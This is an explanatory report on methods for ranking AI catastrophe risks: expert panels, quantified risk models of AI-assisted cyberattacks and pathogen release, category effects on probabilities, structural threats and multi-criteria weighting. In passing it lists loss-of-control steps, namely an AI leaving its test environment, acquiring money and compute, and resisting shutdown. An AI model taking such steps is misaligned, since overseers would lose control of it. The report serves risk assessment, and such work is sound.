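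- **Errors in critical infrastructure** were among the leading causes for LEAP, but the nearest Delphi category, AI that lacks capability or robustness, was outside the top five. The thresholds may explain this, since a failed power grid could easily kill 50 people but would rarely kill a million.
- **False information** owes its place to mean severity, and overreliance to the question about concerns.
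- **Environmental harm** tied for the highest remaining chance of catastrophe under mitigations, but on the judgment of only 34 people and a scale that counts financial losses.

Neither panel's results can show whether misalignment is a larger threat than misuse. The Delphi study puts misalignment a few points below weapons and cyberattacks, but its scale gives extinction the same value as a $100 billion loss. LEAP used a threshold high enough to separate those outcomes, but asked about all AI causes together. The institute could ask the LEAP panel the same question again, with separate answers for catastrophes that people cause deliberately and those in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions.

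## Can quantified risk models put AI threats on one scale?

The experts in both panels had to judge a whole chain of events at once, from a capable AI system to large-scale harm. A quantified risk model splits the chain into smaller questions, such as how many groups will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much harm each success will do, and then calculates the total harm. If analysts modelled every threat this way, they could compare the results in deaths or dollars per year. So far, they have built detailed models mostly for cyberattacks.

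### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with one event and works forwards. Suppose a nuclear reactor loses coolant once in 1,000 years, and each of two safety systems then has a 1% chance of failing. The branch where both fail ends in a damaged core. Multiplying the numbers along that branch gives 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or once in 10 million years.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. For example, an attacker might have a 10% chance of getting one thing and an independent 20% chance of getting another. If the attack requires both, the chance of getting them is 10% × 20% = 2%. If either is enough, the chance of getting at least one is 10% + 20% − 2% = 28%.

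A Bayesian network can also represent a cause that affects several steps at once. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table at each node gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Given new evidence about one node, the analyst can update the others. But the tables double in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so a node with five such causes needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024.

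### A misuse pathway in numbers

In the invented example, misuse had a 6% probability and would kill 2 million people. Suppose the period is ten years and the threat is a group releasing a pathogen. Two groups try each year, and each has to obtain the organism, grow it and release it effectively.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in ten years | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of obtaining the organism | 10% | 15% |
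| Chance of then growing it | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of then releasing it effectively | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Expected successes | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Expected deaths | 40,000 | 120,000 |

The model reproduces the original 120,000 expected deaths, but it also shows that a third of them would occur without AI. An analyst measuring the danger AI adds should count only the other 80,000. Misalignment has no such baseline, because the whole loss comes from AI.

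None of these inputs is certain. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that the number of attempts is within a factor of four of the central figure, the chance of success within a factor of five and the death toll within a factor of ten. With all three at their lowest, the expected loss is 600 deaths, and with all three at their highest it is 24 million. Both extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a formula gives the same answer:

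√(log²4 + log²5 + log²10) = √(0.36 + 0.49 + 1) = 1.36.

90% of the results lie between about 5,200 and 2.8 million deaths, within a factor of about 23 (10^1.36) of the central figure.

The average result is about 740,000 deaths, six times the central figure, because the few highest draws raise the average far more than the lowest ones reduce it. Expected loss is an average, so the ranking should use this figure. Doing so raises the break-even probability for misalignment from 0.015% to about 0.09%, if the death toll from misalignment stays at 800 million. About a third of the disputed range then lies below the break-even point, compared with 6% before, so accounting for uncertainty in the misuse estimates makes the top of the ranking less secure.

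### Three proposals for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's approach to cover as many threats as possible. Assessors work through a long taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what new harms would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They then trace the pathways to each harm and place each pathway in order-of-magnitude bands for likelihood and severity. The output is a report card with combined risk levels and the reasons for them. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question", so they accept less detail on each pathway in return for breadth.

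*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, selects a few representative scenarios and estimates how often each begins, how likely it is to run to completion and how much harm it does. It first estimates these values for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how the values would change if an AI system could solve certain benchmark tasks. The output is a probability distribution for annual harm, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

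*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold, the line between tolerable and intolerable risk. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The networks include defences as well as attacks. The paper illustrates the approach with AI-assisted phishing but does not propose a definitive threshold.

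The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. The company Magic is more specific. One of its thresholds is a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, but this still measures capability rather than the resulting harm. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A similar threshold for AI would put different threats on one scale, but it would require an absolute risk estimate for each threat.

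### The ransomware model

The most detailed published estimates come from SaferAI's nine cyber models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out one of them in full. It covers skilled criminal groups that break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data and encrypt their systems. These are the estimates without AI, with the low and high values marking the 5th and 95th percentiles:

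| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom paid per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attempt succeeds only if the group completes nine steps. The steps least likely to succeed are gaining entry (60%) and running malicious code (50%), and the chance of completing all nine is 6.4%. Multiplying the most likely values gives 128 successful attacks and about $104 million in losses a year. The team runs simulations to find the expected loss because, as in the pathogen example, multiplying the most likely values does not give it.

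Each input comes from its own small model. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 700 affiliates, which carry out attacks using ransomware that another gang supplies, and assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right kind. It then took the 40% that attack companies of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that enter through software flaws, which left about ten groups. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so several of these percentages are rough guesses from industry reports.

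To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in a two-round elicitation. Each had to give about 50 estimates for this one risk model. For the other eight risk models, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for an AI that could solve every benchmark task, which is probably closer to today's systems. AI raised the risk in some scenarios by attracting more attackers and in others by making each attack more effective or more damaging. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

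The two exceptions show why. The estimated risk fell for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Part of the fall therefore came from the shape of the ranges rather than from any effect of AI on hacking.

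### Does splitting the problem help?

Splitting a problem into parts makes disagreement easier to locate. When the human and simulated experts estimated the same ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of costs and of the numbers of attackers and attempts were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The totals alone would not show that the groups largely agreed about how AI helps with each step.

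Publishing the inputs also lets outsiders find mistakes. The figure of 200 attempts a year is a compromise between three estimates: 150 from how much work a group can do, 350 from records of past attacks, and 400 from how often a group needs to be paid. To get 350, the team estimated three or four successes a year from the records, multiplied by ten people per group, and divided by a success rate of 10%. But several of the records count "affiliates", and elsewhere the model treats an affiliate as a whole group. If the affiliates in the records are also whole groups, the estimate would be 35. The success rate also came from the model, so the historical estimate is a weak check on the other two.

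It is less clear that splitting a problem makes the total more accurate. In the September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report discussions in which some experts doubted that detailed models are worthwhile when data are so poor, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy. This was a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it carries some weight because several of the paper's authors, including Murray, build such models themselves.

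A common error is treating the steps as independent. Suppose the 10% figures in the pathogen example are averages across groups that differ in skill. One group in ten is expert and has a 50% chance at every step, while the rest have about a 5.6% chance. The average at each step is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes all three is 1.3%, nearly 13 times the 0.1% in the table. Half the groups that get past the first step are expert, so among the groups that reach each step, the chance of success rises from 10% at the first to 28% at the second and 46% at the third.

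Murray's team asks experts how likely each step is if the previous one succeeded. This is the right question, but the experts still have to adjust for that earlier success in their heads. A Bayesian network could include skill as a separate node, but someone would have to estimate its effects. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten. Most current models assume the inputs are independent, although an AI system that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it.

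An analyst can also make almost any threat look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and leaving a little doubt at each one. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a 35% chance of overall success, and twenty give 12%. Real attackers can retry a failed step or find a way around it. The SaferAI models limit this problem by including a step only if failing at it would end the attack.

Missing pathways also lower the total, so some workshop participants regarded current estimates as lower bounds. That can't be assumed for the cyber models, which also leave out improved defences and assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Those two choices raise the estimates, and nobody knows which errors are larger. A regulator can act on a true lower bound that exceeds a risk threshold, but one that falls below the threshold does not show that the system is safe.

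### Checking a model against events that have not happened

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, and that absence rules out very little. Suppose that in each of the past 20 years, two groups had tried to release a pathogen and failed. Those 40 failures would still be compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a success rate as high as 7%, more than 20 times the rate in the example with AI.

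Ransomware attacks are common enough to allow a better test of risk models. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's figures show no change, something in the model is wrong. But even for ransomware, loss estimates differ between sources, and reports of attacks rarely record whether AI was involved.

When outcome data are missing, analysts can still test parts of a model. They can vary one input at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, or check a single step against a controlled trial in which only some participants have AI help. They can also build several models with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give different estimates of annual damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, which may be all a funder needs. However, if the models omit the same pathway or use the same biased source, their results will match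 because of that shared flaw. If language models supply the inputs for all of them, any bias those systems have about the dangers of AI will affect every result.

### What the models leave out

Quantified risk models cover cyber misuse best. Analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, as a standard list of steps. No comparable list exists for chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control. Biological misuse is at least partly covered, because other researchers have estimated how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. SaferAI intends its method to work for loss of control too, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The workshop paper covers only some loss-of-control scenarios.

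Quantified risk models hardly cover structural threats. SaferAI doesn't claim that its method applies to gradual harms such as labour market disruption, and the workshop paper excludes job losses caused by AI. Wisakanto and colleagues include effects on society in their taxonomy, but their suggested formula for likelihood multiplies the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. A structural threat needs no misuse, so an assessor would have to replace the misuse term.

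Structural threats would be hard to model even with more data. They often have no initiating event and no attempts to count. They can also involve feedback loops, as when one company cuts back on safety testing, its rivals follow, and the first company then cuts further. A standard Bayesian network does not allow such loops. Simulations of many interacting companies or governments might represent this race better, but their results would depend on assumptions about how each one behaves.

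A ranking built from the available models will therefore favour the threats that are easiest to model. Suppose an analyst models misuse fully but can model only one pathway to misalignment, with a probability of 0.01%. Misuse then ranks first, with 120,000 expected deaths against 80,000 for misalignment, even if including the other pathways would raise misalignment's probability to 4% and its expected deaths to 32 million. The structural threat has no figure, and readers may read the blank as zero. If funders then pay for better data on the top-ranked threat, its next model will be even more detailed.

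Modellers began with cyberattacks because the data are better and AI is already increasing the danger. Their estimates can help a company decide which defences to strengthen. Comparing estimates within one kind of threat is reasonable because they are likely to have similar gaps, but that does not justify ranking cyberattacks above loss of control. The units also differ, since SaferAI's cyber models measure harm only in dollars, while an estimate for loss of control would mostly concern deaths.

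A broad assessment with rough bands avoids some of this bias and suits a first comparison across the three classes better than a few precise models. It can't remove the bias entirely, because assessors will think of more pathways in fields that researchers have studied longer. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that areas where they list few problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to state the problems clearly.

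### Which inputs are worth measuring

An input is worth measuring if it is uncertain, if someone can realistically measure it, and if the result could change a decision. In the pathogen example, the death toll accounts for 54% of the spread in the results on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success for 26%, and the number of attempts for 20%. No safe experiment can measure the death toll. The chance of success matters more to an AI developer because AI changes it and safeguards can lower it. Controlled trials can measure some of the steps using harmless substitutes. If a trial found no benefit from AI, the expected deaths at the central estimates would fall from 120,000 to 40,000.

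Of the ransomware estimates, the number of groups has the widest range, from 1 to 40, so better reporting of attacks, including failed ones, would help more than another test of coding skill. Researchers also need tests of how well AI deceives people. The SaferAI team found none that suited its models and had to estimate the effect on phishing from hacking benchmarks.

Work on loss of control is at an earlier stage. A useful first step would be to agree on a list of the steps it would require, such as an AI system leaving its test environment, obtaining money and computing power, and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers could then measure how often current systems manage each step and how quickly people notice. METR's record of incidents is a start on measuring how often. A funder might learn more from even a crude model of this kind than from a tenth cyber model, because it would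 show which steps the experts disagree about.

Until such models exist, an analyst should list the unmodelled threats beside the modelled ones, with a rough range for each from expert judgement. The analyst could instead enter "not estimated", but should not enter zero, because threats go unmodelled when they are hard to study, whether or not they are likely.

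## How do the categories change the ranking?

When an analyst puts modelled and unmodelled threats in one list, the order depends on what the analyst counts as a single threat. Dividing a class moves its parts down the list, because each part has only some of the expected loss, and merging classes moves them up. In the invented example, misuse has an expected loss of 120,000 deaths and ranks above the structural threat, which has the equivalent of 15,000. If the analyst divided misuse into nine equal parts by kind of weapon or attack, each part would have about 13,300 and rank below the structural threat, although no estimate had changed. The analyst would have to divide misalignment into 267 equal parts before each ranked below misuse as a whole.

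Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that anyone who ranks risks has to group them, and that defining the groups requires value choices. Chin cites AI threat taxonomies with three, four and six classes and considers the choice of taxonomy fairly subjective. The four-class taxonomy lists the race between AI developers as a separate class, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AI. The three-class one consists of misalignment, overreliance and single points of failure, with no class for misuse.

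### How the list affects people's probabilities

People also give different probabilities when they see a different list of categories. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) demonstrates this in five studies. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes one with members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study such judgments professionally. They estimated the probability that the society's membership in five years would fall in each of five ranges. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above, while the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

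In another study, business students who had learned some probability theory estimated where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. They knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when this was one of four ranges, and 75% when it covered three of the four. Both medians equal what an even split across the four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ index, the figures were 25% and 50%.

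Fox and Clemen propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. An older explanation is that a detailed list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise forget. To test the two explanations, Fox and Clemen asked people which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. Naming Harvard, Stanford and other rivals within the single category "a school other than Wharton" did not raise the probability people gave to that outcome, but giving each rival its own category did. Reminders therefore cannot fully explain the effect.

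*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated a related experiment with 603 Americans, in which only the wording of the questions varied. People gave a median probability of 23.75% that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, but 15% that the hottest day would be Sunday. The experiment again found a partition effect, but its size varied with the task and was mostly smaller than in the original experiment. There was no reliable difference on a question about share prices or in people's choices between two payments.

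AI catastrophes are probably more like the Jakarta index than the NASDAQ, since even specialists have little direct evidence about them. Suppose an organiser asks experts which class of threat will cause the first AI catastrophe. An expert who starts from equal probabilities gives misuse, misalignment and the structural threat a third each. If the organiser splits misuse into cyberattacks, pathogens and chemical weapons, the same expert starts with 60% for misuse as a whole and 20% for misalignment. Experts would adjust these figures, but perhaps not enough.

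The harm scale in the 2025 Delphi study may have had a similar effect. It had five levels, so dividing probability equally among them would put 20% on catastrophe. The two risks rated most likely to cause a catastrophe had averages close to that, at 21.5% and 21.0%. This does not prove that the experts started from equal shares, and their mean severity ratings for those risks were well above the 3 that equal shares would produce. Still, they might have given catastrophe a higher total probability if the study had split it into two levels, one for up to 100 million deaths and one for more.

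The choice of categories can also change how people divide a budget. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report an experiment in which executive students divided a company's capital. The median share for health care was 33% when they divided it among three product divisions, and 20% when they divided it among six regional subdivisions, only one of which was in health care. A funder who divided $10 million equally among the three classes of AI threat would spend $3.3 million on misalignment. If the funder instead divided it equally among the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository, the category for AI that pursues its own goals would get about $420,000.

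### One event in several categories

The Repository's categories also overlap. Slattery and colleagues define "weapons and cyberattacks" by what people do with AI, and "dangerous capabilities" by what an AI system can do. An attack with a pathogen made using an AI system would fit both. It would also fit "competitive dynamics" if the developer had released the system early to beat a rival, and "governance failure" if regulators had failed to keep up with the technology.

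The overlap does little harm in a catalogue, and Slattery and colleagues deliberately recorded risks as the original sources presented them. But it makes adding the probabilities misleading. Taking the Delphi averages at face value, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the first two categories could range from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counts under dangerous capabilities, to 42.5%, if no catastrophe counts under both. A funder who pays for work on the two top-ranked categories may also be paying twice to prevent the same attack.

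### Structural threats as causes of other threats

Competitive dynamics make up only 1% of the risks in the Repository, but a race between developers could make many of the others more likely. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a misaligned system before testing it thoroughly because it fears its competitors. AI can also change social conditions, as when social media algorithms change a country's politics. The two effects can reinforce each other, as when distrust between states speeds up military AI and the new weapons deepen the distrust. Kilian cites researchers who hold that most AI risks are structural. They may be right about the causes, but a category that includes nearly every risk doesn't help to rank them.

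In the invented example, suppose that racing between developers raises the probability of misuse from 3% to 6% and that of misalignment from 2% to 4%. The original figures already include this effect. Ending the race would then avert 60,000 expected deaths from misuse (3% of 2 million) and 16 million from misalignment (2% of 800 million). If the race also causes all of the structural harm, ending it would avert the equivalent of another 15,000. The structural threat moves from third place to second:

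| Threat removed | Expected deaths averted | Share of total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 32,000,000 | 99.6% |
| Structural (the race) | 16,075,000 | 50.0% |
| Misuse | 120,000 | 0.4% |

The three figures add up to about 48.2 million, but the total expected loss is about 32.1 million. The difference is the 16.06 million deaths that happen only if there is both a race and either a misaligned system or an attacker. Removing either cause would prevent these deaths, so they appear in two rows and the shares add up to 150%.

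The value of ending the race also depends on which problems people have already solved. If researchers had solved misalignment first, ending the race would avert only 75,000 expected deaths, fewer than eliminating misuse would.

The race's second place does not depend on the exact size of its effect or on who is right about misalignment. With misalignment at 4%, the race would rank above misuse even if it accounted for only 0.014 percentage points of that 4% and did not make misuse any more likely. If the race doubles the probabilities of both misalignment and misuse, it ranks second for the sceptic and the most worried party alike. The sceptic, who puts misalignment at 0.01%, gets 120,000 for misuse, 115,000 for the race and 80,000 for misalignment. The most worried party, who puts it at 10%, ranks misalignment first and misuse last.

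That makes work on the race attractive to a funder who cannot settle the dispute, but the doubling is an assumption. Estimating the real effect would require comparing the actual world with one in which developers did not race, and such a world could differ in many ways. If only the most careful developers slowed down, for example, less careful ones might take the lead.

### Can structural harm be catastrophic by itself?

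The 15,000 figure assumes that the structural threat does modest damage on its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this threat could permanently end human control over the future. People influence economies, states and cultures directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because these systems need human work. If competition leads companies to replace that work with AI, people will lose wages and therefore their power as consumers, whose spending accounts for about 70% of US output. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages will have less reason to represent its citizens.

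These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs. Neither requires an AI system to disobey its developer, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent them.

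*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative views of existential risk. The decisive view, which the philosopher Toby Ord takes, treats an existential catastrophe as a single event. On the accumulative view, smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations together cause society to collapse. A taxonomy spreads these harms over several categories, so each could rank low and the list would have no entry for the collapse. Surveys that ask about deaths within five years would also miss a slow decline.

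Suppose an analyst gives gradual disempowerment a 1% probability and judges it as bad as 800 million deaths. Classifying it as a structural threat adds 8 million expected deaths to that class, which then ranks above misuse even without counting the race's effect on other threats. The analyst could instead classify it as misalignment, because people lose control to AI systems. That would raise misalignment to 40 million expected deaths and leave the structural class last.

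Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold as either account describes. Both include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, causing trends to branch or reverse. People's beliefs about AI could matter as much as what AI does, just as depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

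Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. People might try to protect their economic position through the state, but companies would by then have more money to influence it. This explains how resistance could fail without establishing how likely that is. Whether resistance works depends largely on timing, because strikes and votes are most powerful while the economy and the government still need people. Under relative disempowerment, living standards might be rising, so people could wait until after that point to respond.

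Jedlička's argument is a good reason to lower the probability of a smooth decline, but not necessarily the probability of structural catastrophe. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives. An analyst who accepts this should list such upheaval as a separate pathway.

### Ranking pathways and points of intervention

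Ranking the pathways to harm, or the points at which someone could interrupt them, is safer than ranking the classes when threats share causes. Chin traces each pathway from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI system with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Developers could restrict the system at the first stage, and health services could treat people quickly at the last.

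An analyst can then value a measure by how much it lowers the total expected loss, which counts each death once. In the example, suppose a rule on independent testing before release removes a quarter of the race's effect on misuse and misalignment, averting about 4 million expected deaths. Alignment research that cuts misalignment from 4% to 3.6% averts 3.2 million, and a programme that halves misuse averts 60,000. The testing rule ranks first whether the analyst calls it a measure against misuse, misalignment or racing.

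Measures can also overlap. Once the testing rule has reduced misalignment to 3.5%, research that removes a tenth of what remains averts 2.8 million deaths instead of 3.2 million, so an analyst should also estimate the value of likely combinations of measures. Ranking measures also requires estimates of causal effects that nobody has measured well, and the analyst still has to decide whether to count, say, ten testing rules as one measure or ten.

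Analysts should therefore test a ranking with at least one other taxonomy. They can regroup the existing estimates, for example by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, which is one of the Repository's own alternative groupings. However, 20% of the Repository's risks fit neither category. Regrouping also doesn't remove the partition effect, because the experts saw the first list when they gave their probabilities. An organiser could detect that effect by showing each half of the panel a different list. Morgan and colleagues see value in repeating a ranking with different categories but doubt that government agencies have the resources or patience, and suggest that other groups could do it. If two threats change places between reasonable lists, the organiser should publish both orders.

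## How can different kinds of harm be weighed against each other?

The threats' harms differ in kind, however an analyst groups them. The invented example put the structural threat on the same scale as the others by judging its harm equivalent to 50,000 deaths. That figure combines several judgements, including how much income people would lose and how bad it is for them to lose control of their government. A reader who disagrees with the figure can't tell which judgement to dispute. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for scoring options on several criteria and combining the scores with explicit weights. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account in 1976. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual, local, state and federal agencies in the United States now use MCDA widely.

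### From scores to a ranking

An MCDA begins by listing the options, here the threats, and the criteria, which are the differences between options that people care about. Specialists estimate how each option performs on each criterion, and the analyst converts the estimates into scores, usually from 0 to 100. The people responsible for the decision then set the weights. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) separates these roles so that specialists advise on the facts without expressing preferences. A virologist can estimate how many people an epidemic would kill, but has no special authority on how many deaths are as bad as the end of free elections.

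Suppose a new panel rejects the figure of 50,000 and scores the harm that misuse and the structural threat would each do if they happened:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 100 | Misuse | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None | 2.5 million | 80 | 20 |
| Economic loss | None | $10 trillion | 50 | 60 |
| Loss of self-government | None | Ten large democracies lose free elections | 10 | 90 |

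Misuse still kills 2 million people. The panel expects the structural threat to kill 500,000 through poverty and unrest, and to end free elections in nine large democracies.

The panel then sets swing weights, which depend on how much a move from 0 to 100 on each criterion matters. The members pick the criterion with the most important swing, give it 100 points and rate the other swings against it. Some members put deaths first, with 100 points, and give 60 to self-government and 40 to economic loss. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The overall score is the weighted sum:

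Misuse: 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 53

Structural: 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 49

Other members think the loss of ten democracies is as bad as 2.5 million deaths. Their weights are 0.4 for deaths, 0.2 for economic loss and 0.4 for self-government, which give misuse a score of 46 and the structural threat a score of 56.

A sensitivity test finds the weight at which the ranking changes. If economic loss keeps its weight of 0.2 and deaths have a weight of w, self-government has a weight of 0.8 − w. Misuse then scores 70w + 18 and the structural threat scores 84 − 70w. The scores are equal when w is 66 ÷ 140, or about 0.47. Misuse ranks as more severe only when w is above that value.

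Weights like these are exchange rates between harms. The members who put deaths first equate the loss of free elections in one large democracy with 150,000 deaths, while the others equate it with 250,000. The order changes at about 175,000. Few people could say with confidence whether their own figure is above or below that, so neither group should place much weight on its ranking.

Changing the weights can reorder some options without affecting the rest of a ranking. In an example from the UK Treasury's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% swaps the top two of four options. The leader's score falls from 85 to 82.5, while the runner-up's rises from 78.5 to 83. The other two options score no more than 32.5 with either set of weights, so a group divided between those weights could drop both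 options without settling its disagreement.

### Weights depend on the scale

According to the Government Analysis Function, a criterion's weight has to reflect how far apart the options are on it, as well as how important it is. It calls the common practice of setting weights by general importance alone invalid. Safety matters a great deal in a car, for example, but it should have little influence on the choice if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe.

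This mistake could easily happen when someone adds misalignment, which would kill 800 million people, to the panel's list. The analyst might stretch the deaths scale until 800 million scores 100. Misuse then scores 0.25 for deaths and the structural threat 0.06. If the weights stay at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, misuse totals 13.1 and the structural threat 39.0, so the structural threat overtakes misuse although nobody has changed their mind about either. The swing on the deaths scale is now 320 times as large, so its weight relative to the others has to grow by the same factor. The correct weights are about 0.997 for deaths, 0.001 for economic loss and 0.002 for self-government, and they put misuse slightly ahead again.

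It is simpler to keep the existing scale and let the new option score more than 100, as *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests. Misalignment would then score 32,000 for deaths. Capping its score at 100 would compress the range as the risk matrix does, because misalignment would score only a quarter more than misuse.

The scores also have to be proportional to how bad the outcomes are. In the Government Analysis Function's example of an emergency call centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, but raising it from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10, because by then the centre can handle most of the demand. A similar curve for deaths would mean that the two-millionth death mattered less than the first. Few people would defend that, though they may feel that way about large numbers, so a better default is for each death to add the same amount to the score.

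### When it is valid to add scores

A weighted sum is valid only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the level of a third. *Multi-criteria analysis* uses the example of ordering dinner. Most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine depends on the dish. The Government Analysis Function's test for preferential independence is to listen for someone who says "it depends" when asked for a preference, which suggests the criteria aren't independent.

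A member of the panel might well say that the severity of an economic loss depends on whether people also lose political power. Losing $5 trillion could be worse in a country where people can no longer vote for a government that would compensate them. The panel could reduce this dependence by measuring the living standards people end up with instead of economic loss. It should also check for double counting. If the figure for economic loss includes the value of lives cut short by poverty, the same deaths are counted under two criteria.

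Likelihood and severity fail the test because the value of making an event less likely depends on how bad the event is. Suppose an analyst scores both from 0 to 100 and gives each a weight of 0.5. A catastrophe that can't happen gets 0 for likelihood and 100 for severity, for a total of 50. A threat with a 50% probability and a severity of 40 gets 45, so the impossible catastrophe ranks higher. Adding the logarithms of probability and severity, as in the logarithmic risk matrix, avoids this because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

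The panel should therefore use the weighted sum only for the harm a threat would do if it happened, and then multiply by the probability:

| Weights (deaths, economic loss, self-government) | Misuse (6%) | Structural (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2.8 | 16.8 |

The structural threat now ranks first for both groups. It ranks above misuse with any weights, because even on deaths alone it scores 6.0 against 4.8. With these probabilities, the members' disagreement about which threat would be worse does not affect the ranking by expected loss. The ranking does depend on the panel's estimate that the structural threat would kill 500,000 people. If it would kill only 50,000, misuse could rank first, but with the economic weight at 0.2, deaths would need a weight of about 0.79, which would leave almost nothing for self-government.

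Multiplying a harm score by a probability also requires a score of 0 to mean no harm. Many MCDAs instead give 0 to the worst option on each criterion and 100 to the best. Differences between such scores are meaningful but ratios are not, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Multiplying scores by probabilities also ignores attitudes to risk. Someone who would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the worst outcomes needs a utility function, which analysts build by asking people to choose between gambles.

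### The analytic hierarchy process and rank reversal

Many people find it hard to state weights as numbers. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by Thomas Saaty, they instead compare two items at a time, usually on a scale from 1 to 9, and a formula turns the comparisons into weights and scores. In the original version, the options' scores on each criterion must add up to 1, so adding or removing one option changes the scores of the others. This alone can change the order of two other options, which is called rank reversal.

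Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published the best-known example in 1983. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, work through it with three equally weighted criteria:

| Option | Values on the three criteria | AHP score | Score after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
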